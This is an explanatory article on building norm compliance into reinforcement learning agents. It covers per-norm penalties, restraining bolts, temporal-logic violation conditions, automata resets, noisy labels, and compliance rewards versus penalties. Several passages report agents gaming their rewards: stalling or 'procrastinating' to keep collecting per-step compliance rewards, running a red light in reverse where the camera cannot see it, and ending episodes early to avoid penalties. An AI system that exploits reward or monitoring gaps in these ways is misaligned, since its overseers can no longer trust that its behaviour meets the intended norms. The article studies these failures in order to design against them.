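# Specifying rewards norm by norm for reinforcement learning agents, and why the work grows with the number of norms

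## Norms, rewards and what a developer has to write for each norm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning in robotics, vehicle control and parts of the natural sciences. As these agents come to work among people, they become subject to norms that have little to do with their job. Norms are rules about what an agent ought, ought not or may do, and the agent is physically able to break them. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives an ethical example (help an injured person), a social one (keep to the right lane when not passing) and a legal one (stop at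 a red light).

An agent that learns only from scores will respect a norm only if the norm affects the scores. The most direct way to arrange this is for a developer to write a test by hand for the event relevant to each norm and assign points to that event. The work therefore grows with the norm base, which is the set of norms that apply to one agent in one setting.

### How the agent learns

The task of a delivery robot that carries parcels along a town's pavements can be described as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for such problems. The model consists of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. A state consists of the robot's position, the colour of the nearest traffic light, the people nearby and the parcel in its hold. In each state, the robot can choose among several actions, such as driving forward, turning, waiting or handing over the parcel. An action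 leads to a new state with some probability, since a pedestrian may or may not step aside, and earns a reward R(s,a), a number that depends on the state s and the action a. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

The robot's policy, π, is the rule that assigns an action to every state. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is a discounted sum of rewards:

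G = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The value function V^π(s) gives the average return for a robot that starts in s and follows π. Q-learning, which many experiments with norms use, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves that estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Once the estimates settle, the learned policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

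Suppose the robot's task reward, which is its reward for the job with norms left aside, is 100 for handing over a parcel and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.95. The robot is standing at a red light. If it crosses at once, it hands over the parcel five steps later, and the return is 100 × 0.95⁵, or about 77.4. If it first waits four steps for green, it hands over the parcel at step nine, and the return is 100 × 0.95⁹, or about 63.0. The robot will learn to cross on red because the task reward doesn't depend on whether it obeys traffic law.

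Neufeld and colleagues trained agents on a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which eating a ghost earns 200 extra points, and then added a norm against eating ghosts. Agents trained on the game score alone, using two standard learning algorithms, ate about 3.7 and 3.6 ghosts per game. With a penalty for each ghost eaten, both ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games. The first agent's average score fell from about 1,490 to about 870, because it lost the roughly 740 points per game that ghosts had earned but made up part of the loss by winning more often.

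### Kinds of norm

Most norms that come to mind are regulative, meaning they govern behaviour directly. An obligation requires something, and prohibiting an act amounts to creating an obligation to refrain from it. Many norms are conditional. Logicians write O(α|β) for "α is obligatory when β", so "stop if a pedestrian steps in front of you" becomes O(stop | pedestrian ahead).

In one sense, an agent is permitted to do anything that no norm forbids, and a developer has nothing to write for such permissions. Only explicit permissions matter here, because they make exceptions to prohibitions or obligations. For example, the robot must not enter the road at a red light, but it may do so when a police officer waves it on.

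Constitutive norms define what counts as what. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) gives the example that taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided that the person is not the shop's manager. A camera could record the person leaving without paying, but this counts as stealing only because of a rule. For the delivery robot, a constitutive norm might be that having two wheels over the kerb counts as entering the road.

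Such definitions make up more of a rulebook than one might expect. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the example of a traffic rule that drivers may not proceed at a red light, except to turn right if it is safe. A human learner can absorb this as a single rule, but a machine needs at least four norms. The first two are the prohibition and the conditional permission. The third is a constitutive norm under which turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise the permission would not be an exception to the prohibition. The fourth helps define safety, for instance that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe, but a complete definition would need much more.

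### Why norms differ from physical constraints

A norm describes ideal behaviour, and a robot's actual behaviour can fall short of it, whereas a wall stops the robot whatever it has learned. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) list this gap between ideal and actual behaviour among the features that separate norms from the constraints of ordinary safety engineering. They also note that one norm can override another or bring it into force.

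A norm can be overridden in an emergency. For example, a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to break the speed limit. Neufeld argues that a penalty for speeding would be inappropriate in that case, because the conflict between obeying the limit and saving the child arose for reasons beyond the driver's control. If the driver's own earlier choices had caused the conflict, it might be right to attach some penalty to every available option, because this would teach the agent to avoid such situations. The paper left open how to tell the two cases apart automatically.

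The other feature, norms that trigger norms, is clearest in contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only because someone has already broken another norm. AIhub's general-audience article *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives a driving example. The first rule is to keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. The second is that if the car behind has come closer than that, the driver should slow down to open up more room ahead. The second rule never applies if everyone keeps the first, and a developer who treats the first as unbreakable has no way to include the second.

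Alcaraz has useful terms for a norm's status at a given moment. At a green light, the robot's red-light prohibition is not activated. At a red light with an officer waving the robot on, the prohibition is activated but defeated. If the robot enters the road on red and no officer is there, it has violated the norm.

Blocking each forbidden action when the robot attempts it, as a wall would, teaches the robot nothing about planning ahead. Neufeld describes an autonomous vehicle whose road runs through private property that it must not enter. A filter on its actions turns it back only once it reaches the boundary, whereas a vehicle that encountered the norm during training could have chosen another route from the start.

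### The sum, and three decisions per norm

The usual way to bring norms into training is to add their scores to the task reward:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + F₁(s,a) + F₂(s,a) + … + F_N(s,a)

N is the number of norms, and each F is a fixed number when that norm's condition holds and zero otherwise. The agent then learns from R′ the same way it would from R. A developer might write the following for three of the delivery robot's norms.

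| Norm | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter the road at a red light | enters the road; light is red | −20 |
| Exception: an officer waves the robot on | enters the road; light is red; officer is waving | +20 |
| After entering unlawfully, do not stop in the road | is in the road after entering on red with no officer waving; stands still | −50 |

A robot that enters on red scores −20 if no officer is waving it through. If an officer is waving, the first two conditions both hold and their scores cancel to zero. The third row is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only after another has been violated. By then the robot cannot undo the −20, so only a separate score gives it a reason to clear the road instead of blocking it. This row must also include the officer, because otherwise the duty would apply to a robot that crossed lawfully when waved through. The row also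 depends on an earlier event, and researchers often express such conditions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the same construction in a small game about a travelling merchant, who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. Bandits may attack in some areas of the map. Under the "pacifist" norm base, the merchant received −5 for being in a dangerous area and −120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. The researchers designed the map so that the merchant had to pass through the first dangerous area. The trained merchant gave up its goods there, as the second norm requires, and later went around another dangerous area even though it could have collected more by going through. Under a second norm base, the merchant received −100 for taking wood and +100 for taking wood while carrying none, and it took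 wood exactly once.

The developer makes three decisions for each entry in such a list. The first is the condition, the formal test that decides when the score applies. This test relies on a labelling function, which works out which facts, such as "light is red", hold in the current state. One labelling function can serve the whole norm base, but every new norm may need facts that the function does not yet supply. Neufeld and colleagues concede that a ready-made labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real settings, and suggest that object detection from images could provide one.

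The second decision is the sign. A developer can give a penalty when the agent breaks the norm or a compliance reward while the agent keeps it. The restraining bolt, a technique from safety research named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, pays out positive rewards when the agent meets a specification. The 2024 variant that Neufeld and colleagues used for the merchant, the normative restraining bolt, reverses this and pairs violation conditions with penalties. (The +20 for the police officer is no compliance reward, since it only cancels a penalty that should not have applied.)

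The third is the size, or weight, which the norm alone does not determine. Crossing on red was worth 77.4 to the robot and waiting 63.0, a gap of about 14.4, so the robot still crosses on red with a penalty of 10 but waits with a penalty of 20. If the delivery company doubles the reward for a handover to 200, the gap doubles to 28.7, and the robot goes back to crossing on red despite the penalty of 20, although the norm has not changed. The merchant's penalty of −120 is presumably that large because it has to outweigh the value of a cargo. Neufeld and colleagues found their numbers by trial and error. In a later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan call this tuning a weakness of the method and add that a change in the norms means training the agent again.

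### Specifying the reward and embedding it

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) splits this work into two steps. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into rewards. Ethical embedding then combines those rewards with the task reward so that the agent learns to behave ethically. Between the two steps, each objective has a separate reward, which is the setting of multi-objective reinforcement learning.

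Their example is a game about civility. An agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish at another agent, or it can take the time to push it into a bin. The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 at every other step. A normative reward of −10 punishes hitting the other agent, and an evaluative reward of +10 goes to the praiseworthy act of using the bin. Embedding multiplies both ethical rewards by a weight w and adds them to the task reward. Three policies are each best for some range of w, with these expected returns from the starting state:

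| Policy | Task | Normative | Evaluative | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The first policy totals 4.67 − 10w, which drops below 2.27 once w passes 0.24, and the third totals 0.59 + 2.4w, which rises above 2.27 once w passes 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore recommend a weight just over 0.7, such as 0.71. A weight just over 0.24 is enough to enforce the norm, but the agent must also do something good that no norm in the game requires, and this takes the higher weight. They prove that a sufficient weight exists whenever some policy fully meets the ethical objective, and they give an algorithm for finding such a weight. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement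 Learning Architecture* (2025) still uses the same pair of normative and evaluative rewards and the same notion of embedding.

But the algorithm needs a finished specification as its input. People had to write the −10, the +10 and the tests for hitting and binning before it could start. Neufeld took up the distinction to work on that earlier step, and named two problems in it: when to give a reward or punishment, and how large to make it.

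The second of these problems belongs partly to each step. With w = 0.71, the agent in the civility game learns from a penalty of −7.1 and a reward of +7.1, and a developer who had written those figures by hand and skipped the embedding would have trained the same agent. Computing w therefore means the developer does not have to choose the overall scale of the ethical rewards relative to the task rewards. It does not change the proportions among the norms' rewards, because one weight multiplies them all. If the delivery robot's penalties are −20 and −50, their ratio stays two to five whatever the value of w.

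Researchers also sort methods by where the norms come from. Top-down approaches turn norms that people have already agreed on into logical rules or a reward function. Bottom-up approaches let the agent learn acceptable behaviour from data, demonstrations or feedback. Hybrid approaches combine the two, for example by having a rule-based judge score an agent that learns by trial and error. The boundaries between these categories are not strict. Neufeld and colleagues count a reward function designed around agreed norms as top-down, while Alcaraz discusses penalties for prohibited actions under the bottom-up heading. Neufeld and colleagues expect hand-written reward functions to be inadequate for complex systems of norms. Alcaraz makes a related criticism of one of Neufeld's hybrid methods, which takes a great deal of expert knowledge to set up because a developer must still supply every norm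 in advance, along with the thresholds that rank compliance against the task.

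## Writing the condition that says a norm has been broken

Before a robot can lose points for entering the road at a red light, the developer has to turn the English rule into a test that the training program can run at every step to detect a violation. The restraining-bolt method does this with three parts: a labelling function that lists the facts at each step, a formula that describes which sequences of facts count as a violation, and a small state machine that checks the robot's behaviour against the formula during training.

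### From an English rule to a running detector

The labelling function has a fixed vocabulary of facts and, at each step, returns the set of those that are true. For the delivery robot, the vocabulary might include *red* (the nearest light is red), *enter* (the robot enters the road) and *officer* (an officer is waving it on). If the robot enters the road on red with no officer waving it on, the function returns {red, enter}. A whole run produces a sequence of these sets, which logicians call a trace.

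Many systems label only the situation and not the agent's action, which is a problem because many norms are about actions. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the example of a driver who must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into their lane. Without a label for the horn, the developer has to describe honking by its effect, which is that the other car is swerving at one step and not at the next. That description misses a driver who honks without effect, and it wrongly fits a driver who does nothing while the other car corrects itself. Neufeld and colleagues later avoided the problem by adding the agent's action to the labels.

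The formula is written in linear temporal logic over finite traces. This logic has the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), plus operators for time. "Finite" means every trace ends, as a training episode does.

| Operator | Name | True at the current step if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | φ holds at the next step |
| ♢φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| □φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step |
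| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |
| φ R ψ | release | ψ holds up to and including the step where φ first holds, or to the end if φ never does |

An agent complies with a simple conditional obligation, O(α|β), if □(β → α) is true of its trace, meaning that α holds at every step where β does. The violation condition is the negation of that formula, which simplifies to ♢(β ∧ ¬α), meaning that at some step β holds and α doesn't. For the red light, β is *red* and α is "not *enter*", so the condition is ♢(red ∧ enter).

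A standard program then converts the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that can change state each time it receives a new set of labels. It is in a "final" state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula. The red-light automaton needs only two states, "no violation" and "violation", and the set {red, enter} moves it from the first to the second. When the automaton reaches the final state, the training program subtracts the penalty. In the worst case, an automaton can be enormous compared with its formula. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that its size depends mainly on how many temporal operators the formula has and how deeply they are nested, so the automata for most norms stay manageable.

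### Deadlines and exceptions

A red-light violation happens in a single step, but other norms apply over a period of time. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish maintenance obligations, which require keeping a condition true until a deadline, from achievement obligations, which require getting something done before a deadline. In the table, δ is the deadline.

| Norm | Meaning | Violation condition |
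|---|---|---|
| Conditional obligation | whenever β holds, α must hold | ♢(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance obligation | once β holds, α must hold until δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement obligation | once β holds, α must come about before δ | ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |
| Permission as an exception | α is forbidden when β₁ holds, but allowed if β₂ holds too | ♢(α ∧ β₁ ∧ β₂), which cancels the penalty |

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the robot, and the robot must stand still until the way is clear. This is a maintenance obligation, and its violation condition becomes true if the robot moves before the way is clear. An achievement obligation might require that once the robot picks up a parcel, it delivers it before noon. The automaton for this norm needs a third state, "duty pending", which it enters when the robot picks up a parcel. From there, a delivery moves it back to "no duty", and the arrival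 of noon moves it to "violation". Under the formula, a delivery on the same step that noon arrives counts as late.

The middle state is a form of memory, and other designs store the same information elsewhere. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes a rescue robot that, after entering a room, must message the other agents before it leaves. The system adds a fact meaning "waiting", which stays true until the robot sends the message and rules out leaving while it is true.

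Q-learning assumes a reward depends only on the current state and action, but a penalty for a missed deadline also depends on the past. Neufeld and colleagues therefore add the current state of every automaton to the state the agent learns from, so the learning problem grows with each norm.

An exception can be written as a separate entry that cancels the penalty and leaves the prohibition unchanged, like the police officer's +20 in the earlier example. This keeps each formula short, but the entries can interact. Suppose the robot may also enter on red to make way for an ambulance, and the developer adds another +20 for that case. If an officer is waving and an ambulance is coming, the robot scores −20 + 20 + 20 = 20 for entering on red. The developer has to notice the overlap and write a correction for it. Alternatively, the developer can put the exceptions inside the prohibition, as in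 ♢(red ∧ enter ∧ ¬officer ∧ ¬ambulance), but must then rewrite the formula for each new exception.

### Resetting after a violation

Once the event it describes has happened, a formula that begins with "eventually" stays satisfied for the rest of the trace, so its automaton can never leave the final state. The agent would keep receiving the penalty after it had stopped misbehaving, and since nothing it did could change that, it would have no reason to avoid a second violation.

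Neufeld and colleagues solve this by resetting the automaton after a violation. For a simple obligation or an achievement obligation, it goes back to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it goes back to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. If the robot edges forward while the pedestrian is crossing, it must stand still for the rest of the crossing. The 2024 version of the method treated resetting as an extra step, and the 2025 version builds it into the definition of the learning problem.

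Resetting also determines what counts as one violation, which the English norm may not specify. With the condition ♢danger, an agent that spends three steps in a dangerous area commits three violations. A developer who wants to count visits instead could write ♢(¬danger ∧ ○danger), which comes true only when the agent moves from a safe place into a dangerous one.

### The Travelling Merchant

The merchant game from the previous section was designed to test such conditions. The merchant earns points for gathering resources and for unloading them at the market, which is across the map from its home. It loses points for unloading them anywhere else. When bandits attack, it can fight, hand over its goods by unloading them, or try to escape, though escape always fails in these experiments. The labels give the type of square, whether an attack is under way, whether the sun is down, and what the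 merchant is carrying. When trained without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits.

Neufeld and colleagues wrote three norm bases for this game, which contain the following norms between them.

| Norm | Violation or exception condition |
|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas | ♢danger |
| If attacked in a dangerous area, unload | ♢(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) |
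| After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | ♢(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)) |
| Do not extract wood | ♢(tree ∧ extract) |
| Exception: wood may be extracted while carrying none | ♢(tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬wood) |

The first two norms make up the "pacifist" norm base and the last two the "environmentally friendly" one. The exception limits the merchant to one piece of wood without stating that limit, because the merchant is carrying wood after the first extraction and the exception no longer applies. Under the sunset norm, the merchant learned to take a shorter and less profitable route.

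### Why a formula cannot express the obligation itself

These formulas all describe behaviour that breaks a norm, not the norm itself. Translating "α is obligatory" as □α, "α is always true", gives permissions the wrong meaning. "Permitted" is to "obligatory" as "eventually" is to "always", so a permission to turn right would mean that the robot will turn right at some point. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, used a puzzle that combines prohibitions, permissions and a contrary-to-duty obligation to argue that linear temporal logic might not suit real-life norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that this argument applies only to the "always" translation, and that people were wrongly citing it against temporal logic in general.

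Neufeld's dissertation proves that no other translation would work either. Suppose some formula expressed "α is obligatory when β" and was true of exactly the traces that comply with the obligation. Its negation would then express "α is not obligatory when β", which is a permission. No one can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it, and the negation would have to be true of every trace. Any trace that complied with the obligation would make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

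The proof doesn't rule out the more modest approach that Alechina and colleagues defend, in which a formula only picks out the traces that comply. That is enough to detect violations. But the formulas don't represent the norms, so a developer can't use them to work out which duties are in force or whether one norm overrides another. The developer has to work that out first and write the result into the conditions.

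### How a joined formula loses a contrary-to-duty obligation

The pacifist merchant's duty to unload is a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only to a merchant that is already somewhere it shouldn't be. Logicians have long used such duties to test their systems. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) restates the well-known example that one ought not to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to kill gently.

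Suppose the developer joins the merchant's two norms in a single description of good behaviour:

□¬danger ∧ □((danger ∧ attack) → unload)

If the merchant is never in danger, the second half is automatically true because its "if" part never holds. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to □¬danger, which imposes no duty to unload. This matters in training because agents that learn from temporal formulas usually aim, as *SpecRLBench* (2026) puts it, to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Once the merchant enters a dangerous area, that probability is zero whether it unloads or fights.

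Neufeld also considers dropping the first norm and keeping only the duty to unload. The table compares both single formulas with the restraining bolt, which has a separate violation condition for each norm.

| What the merchant does | Joined formula | Duty to unload alone | Separate conditions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids danger | satisfied | satisfied | none |
| Enters, is attacked, unloads | violated | satisfied | danger |
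| Enters, is attacked, fights | violated | violated | danger; failure to unload |

Only the separate conditions distinguish all three cases. Neufeld worked out by hand how the merchant would behave on its map under each single formula. The joined formula would keep it near home forever, because every route to the market passes through danger. The duty to unload alone would let it walk through both dangerous areas. Training has since confirmed the first prediction. When Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant with only the prohibition on danger, it circled near its home until time ran out.

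Separate conditions also work when the second duty does not come later than the first. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that some contrary-to-duty puzzles cannot be solved by looking at when each duty applies, and mentions one about dogs and warning signs. In the familiar version, there ought to be no dog, but if there is one, there ought to be a sign. The conditions ♢dog and ♢(dog ∧ ¬sign) handle this because both can become true at the same step.

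### What the developer still writes by hand

The developer has to write each formula by hand, although its conversion into an automaton is automatic. The developer also chooses the labels and supplies a way to detect each one. The labelling function must be able to recognise a deadline, so "before sunset" works once there is a label for sunset, but for "promptly" the developer has to invent a time limit. The developer also has to decide whether a norm is a simple, maintenance or achievement obligation, because both the formula and the reset depend on the type.

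Permissions can have start times too. In one experiment, the merchant's permission to extract wood began only after 15 steps, and the researchers supplied a separate function that switched it on. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from a later one and then stopped.

Resolving conflicts between norms takes similar work. If one norm requires α when β₁ holds, and a less important norm forbids α when β₂ holds, the developer can restrict the less important norm to cases where β₂ holds and β₁ doesn't. Neufeld says this may be tedious but isn't impossible, and wrote an algorithm that automates part of it. The algorithm takes a set of rules, checks every combination of labels and produces a formula that excludes the forbidden ones. For example, it derives □¬(on ∧ empty) from the rule that people should save electricity when a room is empty and a definition that counts having the lights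 off as saving electricity. People still have to write the rules, and each extra label doubles the number of combinations to check. The finished formula doesn't include the goal of saving electricity, so a reader can't tell from it why the lights must be off.

### When the labels are wrong

This assumes that the labels are correct, but even a very accurate detector can raise many false alarms. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. When a sensor that is right 99% of the time reports a coffee machine, the probability that there is one is only about 65%, because the 106 squares without a machine produce about one false report for every two true ones.

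Violations can be rarer still. If the delivery robot enters on red in one step out of every thousand, and the detector is right 99% of the time, only about one alarm in eleven is genuine. The robot can still learn to tell violations from lawful steps if the errors are random. With a penalty of 20, it loses an average of 0.2 points for a lawful step and 19.8 for a violation. The small average loss on lawful steps also gives it a slight reason to hurry.

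Labelling errors do more harm when they carry over into an automaton's state. If the labelling function fails to register that the merchant was at home, the sunset duty never begins, and if it labels a shed as the market, the duty ends early. Parac and colleagues studied this problem in reward machines, automata that issue rewards as an agent completes the stages of a task. A method that treated sensor readings as correct learned to fetch coffee and bring it to the office when the sensors were perfect, but did much worse when they weren't. Their own method keeps a probability for each state of the automaton. With sensors at 80% confidence, it learned to visit up to three places in order, but its performance began to drop at four and was far worse at five.

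When all the relevant sensors were noisy, agents with a correct handwritten automaton did worse than agents that had learned their own. False readings gradually added up to a belief that the task was finished, and episodes ended too early.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because an agent can learn to exploit them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained an agent to drive along a road, pick up a package and return home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. The agent had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the light when it reversed into the junction. Agents that treated their best guess about each label as certain often ran the red light in reverse to save time. The penalties during training were correct, but if they had depended on the same camera, some of these violations might have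 gone unpunished.

Keeping probabilities instead of best guesses can also fail, because repeated errors are often linked. Li and colleagues describe a mining robot that thinks a certain square has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig as independent evidence, after two digs it will be 51% sure that it has found gold, and it will grow more confident with every further dig, although it learns nothing new by digging in the same place again. In training, agents that reasoned this way dug repeatedly in the same spot. The most reliable method used a model that estimated the automaton's state directly from everything the agent had observed. But such a model works only for the automaton it was trained on, so a developer using this method for norms would have to train a new model whenever a new norm required a new automaton.

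A general-purpose model could do some of the labelling. Li and colleagues gave images of the traffic-light road to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it which facts held. With no special training, it did nearly as well as a labeller trained for the task. The developer still had to describe each fact in words. The methods that used GPT-4o's answers were also the same two that had gone wrong at the junction and in the mine.

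## Whether to reward compliance or penalise violation

A developer can reward the agent while it complies with a norm or penalise it for each violation. If every episode had the same length, the two schemes would teach the same behaviour. In most tasks, though, the agent's choices affect when the episode ends, so whether the agent does its task can depend on whether the score is positive or negative.

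### The original restraining bolt

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) reward compliance in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*. After every step, their restraining bolt checks a list of temporal formulas against the trace so far and adds a reward for each one the trace satisfies.

The bolt can use facts that the agent can't sense. One of De Giacomo and colleagues' examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where the food and the people are. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking this requires the guests' identities and ages and a record of what they have received. Only the bolt has this information, and it passes on only the current states of its automata. They proved that an agent can learn an optimal policy for the combined rewards from its own observations and these automaton states.

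One test of the idea used the arcade game Breakout, where a player clears a wall of bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle. The formula required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. The same restraining bolt worked on an agent that could only move the paddle and on one that could also shoot at the bricks, although the two learned different policies.

A formula like this describes a task that can be finished. The training program ended each episode once the agent had satisfied its formula, could no longer satisfy it, or had run out of moves, so the agent couldn't keep collecting the reward. A standing prohibition is different, because an agent that never breaks it satisfies it at every step.

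### Rewards when there is nothing to obey

The compliance formula for a conditional norm is □(β → α), and β → α is true whenever the condition β is false. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the automaton for such a formula stays in a final state for as long as β is false. The agent therefore collects the reward both when it obeys the norm and when the norm is not in force. AIhub gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car rewarded for satisfying this rule also earns the reward whenever no pedestrians are at the crossing.

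It helps to split the reward into two parts. Let v be 1 on a step when the agent violates the norm and 0 on any other step. If the automaton resets after a violation, the compliance reward for each step is

r(1 − v) = r − rv

Rewarding an agent with r for each step on which it complies is equivalent to giving it r for every step of the episode and subtracting r for each violation. The per-step reward makes no difference if all policies take equally long, but otherwise it favours the slower ones. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents prolong their episodes to collect more of these rewards and get stuck in cycles.

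### Three policies for the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues used a small map of the merchant game, with one dangerous area, one rock and one tree, to show that a better choice of the reward r may not help. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. A norm forbids extracting wood, and the merchant earns r on every step that satisfies □(tree → ¬extract).

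The example compares three policies for the merchant, which starts in the dangerous area. If it obeys, it fights its way out, extracts ore and sells it. If it disobeys, it does the same but also extracts and sells wood. If it stalls, it keeps trying to escape the dangerous area and never succeeds. After 15 attempts it has taken the maximum damage and loses 50 points.

| Policy | Value | Value when γ = 0.9 |
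|---|---|---|
| Obey | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) | 75.4 + 6.51r |
| Disobey | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ | 143.0 + 5.86r |
| Stall | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ | −10.3 + 7.94r |

Obeying beats disobeying only if the reward that the merchant forgoes by extracting wood, rγ⁴, is worth more than the wood, which brings in 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing both by γ⁴ gives

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.14

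Obeying must also beat stalling. The obedient merchant collects r for ten steps and the stalling merchant for fifteen, so the five extra payments have to be worth less than the ore and the avoided damage together:

r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

The left side comes to 1.428r and the right side to 85.66, so r must be less than 59.99. But r must also be greater than 103.14, so no value of r meets both conditions. Three sample values of r show what the merchant would do instead.

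| r | Obey | Disobey | Stall | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | 436 | 387 | disobey |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 | stall |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | 863 | stall |

The merchant switches from disobeying to stalling when r passes about 73.6, and obeying is never the best of the three.

A different discount factor can help. With γ = 0.8, the merchant gives less weight to rewards in the distant future, and any r between about 76 and 123 makes it comply. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the developer may already have tuned γ for the main task and be unable to change it.

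More norms make the problem worse, because the limit of 59.99 applies to the sum of all the compliance rewards that the merchant collects at each step. Even a norm that never comes into force on this map adds a reward at each step, which makes stalling more attractive.

The original restraining bolt can avoid rewarding compliance at every step. De Giacomo and colleagues allow formulas to include a special fact, *Done*, which is true only when the episode is over, so the agent can receive a single bonus at the end. If the merchant received this bonus at the same time as the payment for the ore, any bonus above about 194 would make obeying better than disobeying, and stalling would only delay the bonus. However, a merchant that had extracted wood once would already have lost the bonus and would have no reason to leave the next tree alone.

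### The same example with a penalty

The normative restraining bolt gives the merchant no reward for compliance and takes away r when it extracts wood. The values of the three policies then become:

| Policy | Value when γ = 0.9 | Value when r = 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Disobey | 143.0 − 0.656r | 70.9 |
| Stall | −10.3 | −10.3 |

Neither obeying nor stalling breaks the norm, so the penalty r applies to neither, and obeying is ahead of stalling by 85.7 points whatever the value of r. Obeying beats disobeying when r is above 103.14, the same threshold as before, because losing a reward of r sets the merchant back as much as a penalty of r. r no longer has an upper limit, so a developer who is unsure of the exact threshold can choose a larger number.

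In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues call the tendency to stall "procrastination". They note that Xiao, Li and Wang's 2024 method, which trains agents to satisfy a temporal formula, still has this flaw because it rewards compliance.

### Obligations as sanctions

The normative restraining bolt follows an idea of the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 to define obligation in terms of necessity. In his definition, "α is obligatory" means that if α does not hold, a sanction necessarily follows. The definition attaches no benefit to compliance, so a norm that isn't in force has no effect.

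The restraining bolt turns the sanction for violating a norm into a penalty. When a permission applies, such as a police officer allowing the agent through a red light, a positive reward cancels the penalty. Unlike a reward for compliance, this reward gives the agent no net gain, because the agent receives it only when it would otherwise lose the same amount.

The penalty for an action and the reward for a permitted exception have to match. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a penalty of 88.1 for extracting wood, they set the reward for the exception at 88.1 as well. If a developer later raised the penalty to 120 without changing the reward, the merchant would lose 31.9 points for doing something permitted. If the developer instead lowered the penalty to 60, the merchant would gain 28.1 points each time it used the exception, giving it an incentive to do something that was only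 meant to be permitted.

Even when the amounts match, the agent has to be able to tell the permitted case from the forbidden one. Neufeld and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with a norm base that forbids eating ghosts but permits eating blue ones, so only orange ghosts are forbidden. Agents trained with deep Q-networks ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, slightly more than the 1.85 they ate without norms, and only about one orange ghost in every 19 games. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization also avoided orange ghosts, but ate only 0.73 blue ones per game. Neufeld and colleagues think this algorithm had more trouble telling the ghosts apart, which would explain why its agents avoided many blue ones.

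### When penalties make an agent quit

Penalties carry the opposite risk, that an agent will end the episode early to avoid losing more points. Much of the evidence comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert and is rewarded according to a learned measure of how closely it does so.

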